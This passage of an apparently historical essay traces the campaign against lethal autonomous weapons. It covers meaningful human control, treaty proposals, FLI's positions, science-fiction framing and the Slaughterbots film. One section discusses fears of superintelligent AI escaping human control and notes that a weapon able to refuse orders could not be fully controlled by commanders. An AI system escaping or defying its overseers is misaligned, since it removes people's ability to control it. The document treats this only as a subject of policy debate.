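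Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person has to take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for what happens. Control must also extend to each attack. One attack may hit several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon then makes further attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

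A sentry gun that an officer leaves in automatic mode overnight would fail this standard if two people came into view hours apart. Missile defences come closer to meeting it. Article 36 noted that supporters of these systems rely on the operator's understanding of what the sensor reacts to and control over where and for how long it is switched on. Article 36 did not reject that argument, but it complained that British doctrine set no limits on either.

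Article 36 also had a philosophical reason for insisting on human control. The ministry had called proportionality a problem "difficult for a machine to solve", which implies that it has a solution. Article 36 replied that nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, and that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose not to. Engineers would not want to build a machine that is free to break the law. If this is right, better software would not remove the need for a person, although a government could reply that the commander who deploys the weapon is still making the choice.

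Other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, as *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observes. Diplomats could therefore take it to mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. Human Rights Watch meanwhile moved the phrase into its definition of fully autonomous weapons. In 2012 it had defined them as weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention". By 2016, in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, it defined them as weapons that do so "without meaningful human control". The ban and the demand for control now matched by definition, but nobody could say whether a weapon was fully autonomous without first deciding how much control was enough.

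The signatories left the same question open. They defined autonomous weapons as those that act without human intervention, but asked for a ban on the ones "beyond meaningful human control". Either that phrase is redundant, or some autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control and would stay legal. A possible example is a loitering munition that attacks only tanks, for ten minutes, over a stretch of desert its operator has just surveyed. I doubt many signatories had considered which reading they were endorsing.

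Five years later, Jones (2020) acknowledged in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that the definition was still under discussion, but held that all the versions rested on the belief that a human must take part in any decision to kill a person. Jones therefore does not object to missile defence, whose targets are not human. Article 36 wanted human control over every attack, including one on an empty vehicle.

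The phrase suited both groups because neither had to settle this. The campaign could use it to derive duties for governments, and the researchers could use it to separate the weapons they opposed from the military AI they accepted. People who disagreed about how capable machines would become could also use it to ask for the same thing.

### The compromise at Max Tegmark's house

In late 2019 Tegmark invited a small group to his house in Boston to look for a way out of the diplomatic deadlock. The group included both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, with AI researchers and experts from military, diplomatic and arms control backgrounds. According to Russell, who was there, they seemed to be making no progress until they began to consider a limited ban. States would agree on a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would ban small anti-personnel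 weapons but not larger ones.

Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia had developed a new bullet that exploded inside its victim, and its diplomats feared that other armies would race to copy it. They called a meeting of governments, which agreed to ban exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell says that states still more or less observe the ban.

Russell saw two advantages in a similar rule for autonomous weapons. It could prevent swarms of small drones from becoming weapons of mass destruction, his main concern since 2015. He had imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container that held a million of them. The rule would also let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none would need to fear that a rival would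 surprise it with one. After the Geneva talks failed again in 2021, he thought such an agreement would be better than nothing.

But Russell also thought that banning only the small weapons was far from ideal. States that did so would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit as they competed to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market would probably appear. Russell believed the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple. States may not use even irritant gases in war, although many allow their police to use them.

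The limit would also have been difficult to choose. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate, carries three pounds of explosive, so a minimum payload of 400 grams would leave it legal. A size limit wouldn't help inspectors much either. They could easily weigh a drone, but small drones with human pilots would still be legal, so inspectors would also have to find out whether a drone needed a pilot. The sentry gun is heavy, so the ban would not cover it.

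Article 36 drew a different rule from the same declaration at about the same time. Its policy note *Targeting people* (2019), which Maya Brehm wrote for the November treaty talks, cites the ban on exploding bullets as a precedent for banning weapons based on whom they are used against. Her other examples are blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and incendiary weapons. A rule about targets would cover both the sentry gun in automatic mode and a large autonomous aircraft that attacked people.

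Brehm wanted a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons but argued that it would not be enough. She was answering a German army paper from October 2019, which had suggested that prohibiting certain lethal weapons aimed primarily at people would suffice. Brehm objected that weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside or near them and raise many of the same ethical and legal problems, though some uses might be justifiable. Her note does not discuss a minimum weight, but her objection applies even more strongly to the Boston proposal. An autonomous drone that destroyed lorries would kill their drivers, and it could be as large as its maker liked.

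### From a complete ban to prohibitions and regulations

The campaign was revising its demand in 2019. In March Mary Wareham told the treaty talks that the campaign's preferred option was to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. She added in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019) that the treaty should make such control a principle. In October the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) still introduced itself at the UN General Assembly as a coalition working to "preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons".

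A month later it published a more elaborate plan, which Bonnie Docherty had prepared with her Harvard students. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) proposes a treaty covering every weapon that chooses its targets by processing sensor data. States would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit weapons that by their nature cannot be kept under such control, for instance because they are too complex for their users to understand. Other weapons covered by the treaty would be legal only under rules that kept people in control.

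Docherty sorted the elements of control into three groups. Operators should understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to deliberate. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, pass on relevant information and allow a person to intervene after activation. There should also be limits on how long it runs, over what area and against what types of target. None of these is enough by itself, and she left negotiators to decide which to make compulsory. The following May, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) defended the word "control" against "judgment" and "intervention", which it thought implied a weaker role for people.

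Docherty also suggested that the treaty "could" prohibit weapons that target people even if they operate under meaningful human control. These weapons have to recognise people by data such as weight, heat or sound, and she considered killing somebody on that basis a violation of dignity. This went beyond the original demand. Under such a ban, a sentry gun would be illegal even if its commander knew exactly what its sensors react to, switched it on for only one hour and watched it throughout.

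The owners of such a gun might offer to fence off the area and keep civilians out. Brehm's *Targeting people* anticipated this argument. The law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, but anyone who strayed into a fenced danger zone might have to show that they were not a target. I find this objection more persuasive than the claim that sensors will never be accurate enough, because it applies however good the sensors are.

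The 2019 plan was therefore stricter than the original demand because it covered missile defences instead of calling them "automatic" and leaving them out, but it was more permissive because it only regulated some of the weapons it covered. This solved an old problem, since the campaign no longer needed a definition that separated Iron Dome from a killer robot. The idea was not entirely new, as Article 36 had presented the ban in 2013 as one part of a broader duty to keep individual attacks under human control. By October 2020 Human Rights Watch was saying that the campaign and most of the treaty's members wanted an instrument to "prohibit or restrict" the weapons.

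This approach owes much of its authority to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which recommended in 2021 that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The recommendation became known as the two-tier approach. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an article for the 2026 review conference, the ICRC again calls on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. The ICRC says the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

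Docherty's plan came out well over a year earlier, so the campaign did not simply copy this. Some of the influence ran the other way even before that plan, since Brehm's note quotes an ICRC suggestion that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. But governments that would hesitate to endorse an activist coalition's plan could more easily support the ICRC, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reports that in October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to agree on prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, the campaign's account of the UN meeting of May 2025, attributes the two-tier approach to the ICRC.

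The ban on targeting people proved the hardest to get into a treaty text. In 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, but the Geneva expert group's draft at that point did not prohibit it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained in August that states had not addressed the issue and had to "go even further". Article 36 had already judged that states were unlikely to fix this soon.

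Docherty urged states to adopt the draft anyway. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement she delivered on 1 September, she said the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but this could "wait for negotiations". She wanted to protect the draft's existing requirements for a responsible chain of command, limits on time, space and targets, and a way to deactivate the weapon, as well as its rule that only a human could change the weapon's mission. She also asked that "human" qualify both "judgment" and "control", so HRW was by now accepting "judgment", which the campaign had considered too weak in 2020, provided "control" stayed beside it.

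As late as 2016, HRW had rejected anything short of an absolute ban, so this was a considerable concession, though only about the order of work. It is also the reverse of the Boston compromise, which would outlaw small drones and impose no standard of control on anything larger. A treaty based on the draft would regulate how people control autonomous weapons of every size, but might allow a sentry gun under an officer's control to shoot people.

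### "Digital dehumanisation" and targeting by recommendation

The campaign broadened its objections to the weapons as its treaty demands became more precise. It now uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for machines reducing people to data that is then used in ways that harm them. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* says that technology should not reduce people to "stereotypes, labels or just a pattern of 1's and 0's". The campaign opposes autonomous killing in policing and border control as well as in war.

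Digital dehumanisation develops the older argument from dignity. In 2012 HRW had stressed that machines lack qualities such as compassion and an understanding of human life. The newer term focuses on how the process treats a person as a set of measurements. It also covers discrimination. Brehm gave the example of "signature strikes", in which American drone crews attacked groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern, without knowing who they were. Critics argued that the patterns put civilian men of military age at particular risk. People made the decisions in those strikes, but a programmer who wrote such a pattern into a weapon would build in the same bias.

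The wider scope matters for the sentry gun because a border guard's weapon may kill somebody in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. Docherty chose the words "use of force" in 2019 partly so that the treaty would also cover law enforcement.

In 2025 the campaign expanded its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to include AI-enabled targeting systems, decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors". Nicole van Rooijen, who became executive director that January after more than a decade at the ICRC, announced the change in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. She describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects a person's data without informed consent and can end with an algorithm that targets that person. The campaign's primary objective is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

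There is a good argument for the extension. Article 36 (2015) had insisted that meaningful control be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". An officer who approves a computer's list of targets at a few seconds each may be doing little more than that. If the campaign ignored systems that produce such lists, an army could escape its criticism by having a person approve every strike. But the founders had kept to one demand and declined to campaign against armed drones, so that many organisations could agree. The pipeline of harm includes data protection, policing and the conduct of investors, and members may find it harder to agree on what governments should do about all of these. Keeping the treaty as the main goal limits the risk of disagreement.

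### FLI's position today

FLI moved in the same direction as the campaign on the treaty itself. In 2020 Jones still called a legally binding ban the ideal outcome, but wrote that FLI was open to working on lesser measures in the meantime. These included national laws, weapons reviews, political declarations and an international understanding about the limits existing law sets. Jones expected them to supplement a ban and help build the political will for one.

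The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* now calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or function beyond meaningful human control. FLI wants states to regulate the others, and says the Red Cross shares this view. It no longer uses the word "offensive". The sentry gun in automatic mode and the small drone would both be illegal because they target people, whichever side of the border the gun defends. FLI and the campaign now agree completely on these two weapons, and differ on missile defence mainly in how they reach the result. Jones placed missile defence outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, whereas the campaign's plan keeps it inside the treaty and regulates it.

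Jones and the campaign differ more on AI that only advises. Jones listed support for human decision-making among the "acceptable and beneficial" military uses of AI, along with tools that help to distinguish legitimate targets and so might reduce civilian deaths. Since 2025, the campaign has treated decision-support systems as part of the problem. Jones might accept an officer working through a machine's list of suggested targets, as long as the officer really makes the decision, but the campaign would also want to know whose data produced the list.

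## Science fiction, superintelligence and the timing of the threat

Several of the letter's most famous signatories had also been warning that AI might escape human control. Journalists often conflated that fear with the fear of autonomous weapons, which was awkward for a coalition trying to persuade diplomats to take an unfamiliar subject seriously.

### Runaway machines and obedient ones

Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) reported Elon Musk's remark that AI research could be like "summoning the demon", along with his $10 million gift to FLI. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* noted that Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to The Conversation, Steve Wozniak was more relaxed and thought people would be fine if robots took over, because they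 would become the robots' pets.

None of this is in the letter, but it affected the coverage. *No sci-fi joke* (2015), AFP's report on the day of the letter's release, included one picture caption about the "Terminator" films and another recalling Hawking's warning. It also quoted Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, who said that Hawking expected an "Apocalypse with robots" when "we are far from making killer military robots". The letter had not predicted an apocalypse. Rodriguez was using the weakness of that prediction against the letter's own claim, and any diplomat who wanted to dismiss the letter could do the same.

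The two fears are about different failures. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, imagine a system that pursues goals nobody intended and that nobody can stop. The robot in Human Rights Watch's (HRW's) example has no goals of its own and fires at children with toy guns because it misreads what it sees. The swarms that Stuart Russell warns about do exactly what their owner wants. HRW's and Russell's arguments for a ban would hold even if nobody ever built a superintelligent machine.

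In 2019 Mary Wareham told the treaty talks that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was not driven by concerns over "killer robots running amok" but by the threats that the weapons pose to "our very humanity". This slightly oversimplifies the campaign's concerns. A weapon that attacks people its operator never meant to attack has run amok in the ordinary sense, and HRW had been warning about that since 2012. The campaign did not fear that machines would turn on humanity of their own accord.

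Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who founded ICRAC, thought people were too impressed by AI. In 2009 he told Times Higher Education that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction", and warned against mistaking speech perception or face recognition for true intelligence. An interview introduction reproduced by ArtsJournal describes him as a former believer who had come to see AI as a "dangerous myth" that could lead to "unintelligent, unfeeling" robot soldiers. If Sharkey is right, the danger comes from generals who trust machines with too little intelligence. Talk of superhuman AI could increase that danger by encouraging generals to overrate the machines they are buying.

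FLI also rejected the science-fiction version of the threat. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Max Tegmark lists a takeover by an "evil" superintelligence among the top myths about AI. But FLI thought the risks from autonomous weapons and superintelligence were connected, and it explained how in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, about three years after releasing a film about the weapons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) FLI was addressing people who worried about global catastrophe and who, it suspected, considered autonomous weapons a minor issue.

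Its main argument was that by cooperating on the issue of autonomous weapons, governments could practise the cooperation they would need for more powerful AI. Emilia Javorsky later made the same argument in the 2021 podcast. FLI also saw technical parallels. Early systems of both kinds may be dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. For weapons, the first danger matches Sharkey's concern about stupid robots, and the second matches Russell's concern about accurate ones.

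HRW valued a soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order as a check. A weapon that could not refuse orders would remove this check. One that could refuse would preserve it, but commanders could not fully control such a weapon, which is what the AI safety community fears from advanced AI. Leaving the decision to kill to a person avoids both problems, and FLI and HRW reached this same conclusion starting from different concerns.

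The connection helps FLI more than the campaign. FLI can treat a weapons treaty as practice for a harder problem, but the prospect of superintelligence does not strengthen the campaign's arguments about civilians, accountability and dignity. Governments might resist a treaty more if they saw it as the first step towards controls on all advanced AI. FLI has since openly pressed for such controls. In an AFP report on SpaceWar, Tegmark said companies should not aim for superintelligence without a regulatory framework.

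Some AI researchers prefer to treat autonomous weapons and superintelligence separately. The 2024 conference paper *Position* objects that autonomous weapons have received comparatively little attention next to superintelligence, although worrying about them requires fewer assumptions about how the technology will develop.

### The name "killer robots"

Like its allies, the campaign drew on science fiction, putting "killer robots" in its own name. In an October 2013 press release, Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted Steve Goose as warning that the robots might turn from a "science fiction nightmare" into "a deadly reality", and said that nobody had yet developed them.

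Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied how the campaign handled this imagery. Scholars had often claimed that popular culture influences global policy but had seldom tested this by observation, so for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed key campaign events as a participant.

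She had already described many of her findings in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). Journalists were comparing military robots to the Terminator by 2007, years before the campaign existed. When ICRAC first asked disarmament groups for help, they refused because they feared people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. When they later took up the issue, they adopted the campaign's name partly to preempt ridicule. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, compared this to a character in "Game of Thrones" who turns an insult into armour. He thought it effective to mention science fiction once and then move on to the real world.

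The campaign chose its other symbols to soften the name. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In reports and in meetings with governments, campaigners spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" instead of "killer robots". Carpenter found that no campaigner mentioned Robocop or the Terminator on the floor at the first treaty talks in May 2014. It was defenders of the weapons who brought up science fiction, to portray the campaign's case as hype.

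The campaign was less strict about science fiction outside the conference room. Carpenter's references include two articles Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The second is dated 7 May, days before the talks. The campaign seems to have used science fiction to get people's attention, then dropped it once that had worked. Even so, Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging* attributed most of the science fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers.

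Critics such as Gregory McNeal of Forbes accused the campaign of scare tactics. Carpenter tested the accusation in 2013 with a survey of 1,000 Americans, described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and the other half a question about "killer robots". The difference between the two groups' answers was small and within the margin of error.

openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that, overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the new campaign. HRW cited a figure of 68% as evidence of the public conscience, but that figure appears to come from the same survey with the undecided left out. If so, the "killer robots" label did not produce the public support that HRW claimed.

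Carpenter and Kevin Young later looked at films as well as labels, as they reported in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards, to test whether a reminder of the films changed people's views. It did not in the sample as a whole. The small minority who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and more strongly if they had just been asked about the films.

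These results are good evidence against the charge that the name frightened people into opposing the weapons. They are weaker evidence on whether films had already shaped people's idea of a military robot before the survey, since a change of wording cannot undo that. They also concern the American public, whereas the campaign needed to persuade diplomats. Diplomats may still use the name as an excuse to avoid the subject, even if it neither frightens nor amuses the average voter.

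### Twenty years or eighteen months

Supporters of a ban disagreed about when the weapons would arrive, which made the ridicule matter more. Russell recalls that in 2015 HRW and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates were saying that the weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". He writes that he could not understand their reasons for this figure. His robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops", and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" for some scenarios.

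He based his own view on the parts that already existed. Engineers had quadcopters and other vehicles to carry a weapon. Software in self-driving cars could track people, and programs that played video games could make tactical decisions. Remotely piloted drones already carried missiles and guns. He thought a weapon would be easier to design than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes, whereas armed forces would be satisfied with a weapon that worked 80% of the time.

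HRW would not have been satisfied with that, since some of the remaining 20% might be dead civilians. This may explain part of the gap, because building a machine that finds and kills people is much easier than building one that does so lawfully. People also differed over what counted as autonomous. The Economist's *Once were warriors* separates weapons with narrow autonomy from those with "general" AI, which are perhaps 20 years away and could plan, solve problems and learn from experience.

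The British government defined autonomous weapons especially narrowly. Russell told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the government kept the word "autonomous" for machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent" and called most other such weapons "automated". When AI researchers asked the government to consider a ban, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, replied in 2016 that fully autonomous systems were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all", and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Under the government's definition, a promise never to use autonomous weapons would restrict Britain very little.

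The campaigners' estimate of 20 to 30 years suited a preemptive ban because no army would have to scrap anything and manufacturers had no product to defend. Governments could act as they had on blinding lasers, but they could also conclude that there was no hurry. Wareham records that in November 2017 the United States and the United Kingdom called it "too early" to support a prohibition, while Israel gave the weapons' "futuristic nature" as a reason to move slowly.

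An estimate of 18 months removed that excuse but created other difficulties. The 18 months, counted from Russell's talk in Geneva in April 2015, ended in October 2016, before states had set up their formal group of experts. A treaty would almost certainly have come too late to be preemptive. If engineers could assemble such a weapon that quickly from existing parts, engineers in many other countries could too, which made a ban more urgent but harder to enforce.

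The letter's estimate of "years, not decades" was a better basis for a preemptive ban. Under that estimate, governments had enough time to negotiate if they started soon, since the mine ban had taken less than two years once its supporters left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The estimate also set no specific date that could pass and embarrass the signatories.

The Kargu, a Turkish drone unveiled by its maker in 2017, suggests that the signatories judged the timing about right. A 2021 UN report said that Kargus had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Turkey disputes that the drone was ever autonomous, and in 2023 its ambassador accused the drone's critics of slander. Russell told the Lords that he had kept copies of the original advertisements, which claimed that the drone could hit people autonomously using face recognition.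 The advertisements don't establish what the drone did in Libya. But if the UN's account is correct, armed forces were using an autonomous weapon five years after the letter.

Russell's colleagues estimated what engineers could build, not when armies would use it, so the slower arrival of autonomous weapons does not prove them wrong. Russell told the Lords that the Manhattan Project took only about two years to turn barely understood physics into an atomic bomb. That comparison suggests that autonomous weapons were delayed mostly by choice.

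### "Slaughterbots"

Russell blamed the Terminator films for much of the confusion. Pictures of the Terminator led people to think that autonomous weapons were science fiction, or that the danger was Skynet, the software in the films that becomes conscious and tries to kill everyone. He decided that the subject needed different pictures, and in 2017 he and his colleagues made "Slaughterbots", a film of just under eight minutes, with money from FLI and help from the film and effects company Space Digital.

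In one of the film's two storylines, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny quadcopter and explains how a buyer could use it for selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones seldom seem to miss, and they are dangerous because they follow orders and never rebel. The film dramatises Russell's argument about mass destruction.

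Russell first screened the film on 13 November 2017 at a campaign briefing in Geneva, on the first day of the formal expert group's first meeting. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), FLI's announcement, included Sharkey's explanation that the campaign wanted to stop armed forces from automating the selection of targets and the use of violence. He said that it did not want to stifle innovation in AI or to ban autonomous systems "in the civilian or military world".

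Russell says the Russian ambassador responded to his presentation by angrily asking why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. In an interview reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Russell recounts the same objection but remembers the ambassador as "sneering and sniffing" rather than angry. Campaigners had themselves said for years that the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, so they could not easily call the ambassador's estimate absurd.

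CNN (2017) called the film "perhaps the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017", and Wareham credited it with a central part in the press coverage of the talks. Russell says that stills from the film gradually replaced Terminators in news illustrations, and that many of his AI colleagues thought the salesman's presentation was real. FLI released a sequel in 2021, before the next CCW review conference. The original had more than 70 million views by then, according to FLI's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021).

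The film's effect on the diplomats is harder to see. The number of states calling for a ban rose from 19 to 22 that November, when Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined, but nothing connects their decisions with the film. The meeting ended with a plan for two more weeks of discussion in 2018. When reporters asked the chairman, Amandeep Gill of India, about the slow pace, he said that "the robots are not taking over the world" and warned against "dramatising" the issue, according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks (Update)* (2017). He was dismissing a robot takeover like the one in "The Terminator", whereas the film had shown people using robots to kill other people.

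Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security criticised the film more carefully. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he wrote that it worked "great" as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. His quarrel was with four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction
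- nobody will have an effective defence against them
- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can organise large, coordinated attacks

Scharre considered these assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. The assumption about mass production matters most for a ban, because Russell's case is that states should agree not to start mass production. A treaty would prevent little if governments would never build the drones in such numbers, but if they might, the film's scenario is a reason to negotiate even though the rest of it is exaggerated. The film gives no evidence either way, and it shows the disaster but not why any government would have ordered the drones.

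Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues from FLI answered Scharre point by point. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre observed that people could agree on what was technically feasible and still disagree about what would happen. He thought the disagreement was as much about politics and institutions as about engineering. That is a fair description, and it means that AI researchers' signatures can settle only part of the dispute.

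People worried about superintelligence also criticised the film. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* reports that some considered it a distraction from the "real risk" of AI that improves itself without limit. The article concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. It suggests that autonomous weapons would become a global catastrophic risk only if AGI arrived late, defences lagged behind, armed forces wanted swarms for killing civilians, and a drone cost less than a dollar. Russell told the Lords he guessed that one might cost as little as a landmine, about £6.

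### Press reports that merged the groups

Journalists were confusing autonomous weapons with science fiction before the 2015 letter. In 2013, as the campaign was getting under way, International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines* said that Article 36 had launched it and was warning of "self-aware autonomous robots". Article 36 had actually complained that British policy did not define human control.

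The letter's famous signatories added to the confusion. AFP wrote in July 2015 that Musk had urged the public to "join the campaign", although his message asked people only to sign the letter. In August 2017 the heads of more than a hundred technology companies signed another open letter. BetaNews' *Elon Musk and other tech leaders form The Campaign* reported that they had "joined forces to form The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and illustrated the story with a robot skull. Seven organisations had agreed to form the campaign almost five years earlier, and Musk's company was not among them.

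A few months later, Robotics Law Journal (2018) made the opposite mistake, saying that the campaign had created "Slaughterbots". A caption in The Independent also credited the campaign with the film. This mistake was easier to make because the campaign had hosted the first screening and "slaughterbots" means much the same as "killer robots".

The BetaNews version did more damage to the way the campaign presented itself. It replaced veterans of the landmine treaty with technology executives and made Musk look like the movement's founder. His best-known remark about AI compared developing it to summoning a demon, while the campaign repeatedly told diplomats that it was not afraid of runaway machines.

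## The partnership after 2015

After 2015 the campaign and the researchers spoke at the same meetings and asked governments for nearly the same treaty, and some campaign members signed the researchers' documents. Journalists understandably confused the two groups. But the groups never merged, and for most of the next decade they did different kinds of work.

### Who did what

The researchers were better at getting attention. Newspapers around the world covered their letters because famous people had signed them, and "Slaughterbots" probably reached far more people than any legal report. The researchers could also testify about the technology with some authority, as Stuart Russell did in Geneva, The Hague and London.

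The campaign's work was slower, and much of it took place within individual countries. In 2018 it began making small grants to its member organisations, and within a year it had supported 69 projects in 34 countries, according to its *Report on Activities 2018* (2021). Its membership rose from 68 organisations in 29 countries in January 2017 to 100 organisations in 54 countries at the end of 2018. The campaign also paid for 29 campaigners from 22 countries to attend diplomatic meetings. Campaigners persuaded the Belgian parliament's defence committee to adopt a resolution that supported a prohibition and committed Belgium to keeping the weapons out of its armed forces.

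Some of the results the campaign reports are harder to credit to it. In July 2018 the campaign supported a seminar for representatives of 12 African states, and in August the African Group told the treaty talks in Geneva that it wanted a ban. The group had already said this in April, so the seminar may have strengthened the group's position but can't have created it.

The campaign also had lawyers who could tell sympathetic diplomats what a treaty might contain. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) records that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch (HRW) presented the campaign's proposed treaty elements at an online forum Germany held for 63 countries in April 2020. The campaign was willing to share a platform with people who disagreed with the researchers. Paul Scharre, who had attacked "Slaughterbots" a few months earlier, spoke at its April 2018 briefing on meaningful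 human control.

The two groups' work sometimes overlapped. In December 2020 the Dutch peace organisation PAX, a campaign member, gathered 170 Dutch scientists to sign their own letter. The campaign was also involved in one of the best-known protests by technology workers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees demanded that the company stop work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google consulted Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator. The company agreed to leave the project and promised not to design or deploy AI for use in weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

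Still, the campaign seems to have left the technology world largely to others. In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hoped to hire someone to deal with the technology sector if it could raise enough money. By March 2021 it had five staff, including a government relations manager hired in Geneva in September 2020, but nobody in the technology job.

### A letter, a boycott and a pledge

On 21 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies published an open letter to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The signatories included Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The CCW's new expert group was due to hold its first meeting that day, but the UN had cancelled it because some states had not paid their dues.

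The founders warned of a "third revolution in warfare", urged governments to find ways of preventing an arms race and protecting civilians, and offered their engineers' technical advice to the expert group. They did not use the word "ban", so the headline of the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) overstates what they wrote. The campaign explicitly called on states to start negotiating by the end of 2018 on a new CCW protocol that would ban fully autonomous weapons in advance, according to Common Dreams' *Demanding Ban on Killer Robots, Tech Experts Warn* (2017).

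The letter showed how the partnership could work without much coordination. The founders attracted the press, and the campaign told interested reporters and diplomats what governments should do next. The campaign still did not get what it wanted. The expert group met that November, but by the end of 2018 its members had agreed only to keep talking.

The boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, had a quicker result. In February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for military AI research with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In April Toby Walsh, who had announced the 2015 letter with Russell, organised a boycott by more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries. They refused to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. KAIST replied that it did not have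 "any intention" of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and Walsh called off the boycott within days.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed KAIST's promise among the achievements of its national campaigning, but this overstates its role, since the pressure came from researchers. A university depends on foreign colleagues for joint papers, visits and reputation, which aid workers or lawyers could not have threatened to withhold. But KAIST gave up little by making the promise. If, as it maintained, it had never planned to build such weapons, the boycott changed only what it said in public. A boycott by researchers would also be much weaker against an army or an arms company, which doesn't need visiting academics.

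On 18 July 2018, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone who did. The pledge was close to the professional code that Russell had suggested to HRW in 2013, and it required more of signatories than the 2015 letter had.

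The reasoning in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* also differs from that of the 2015 letter. The pledge starts with the moral argument that people should not let machines take lives when others, "or nobody", will be culpable. The 2015 letter left out this accountability gap. The pledge then turns to arms races, oppression and the danger that the weapons would destabilise every country. It ends by referring readers to the campaign's website and another site on autonomous weapons for more information.

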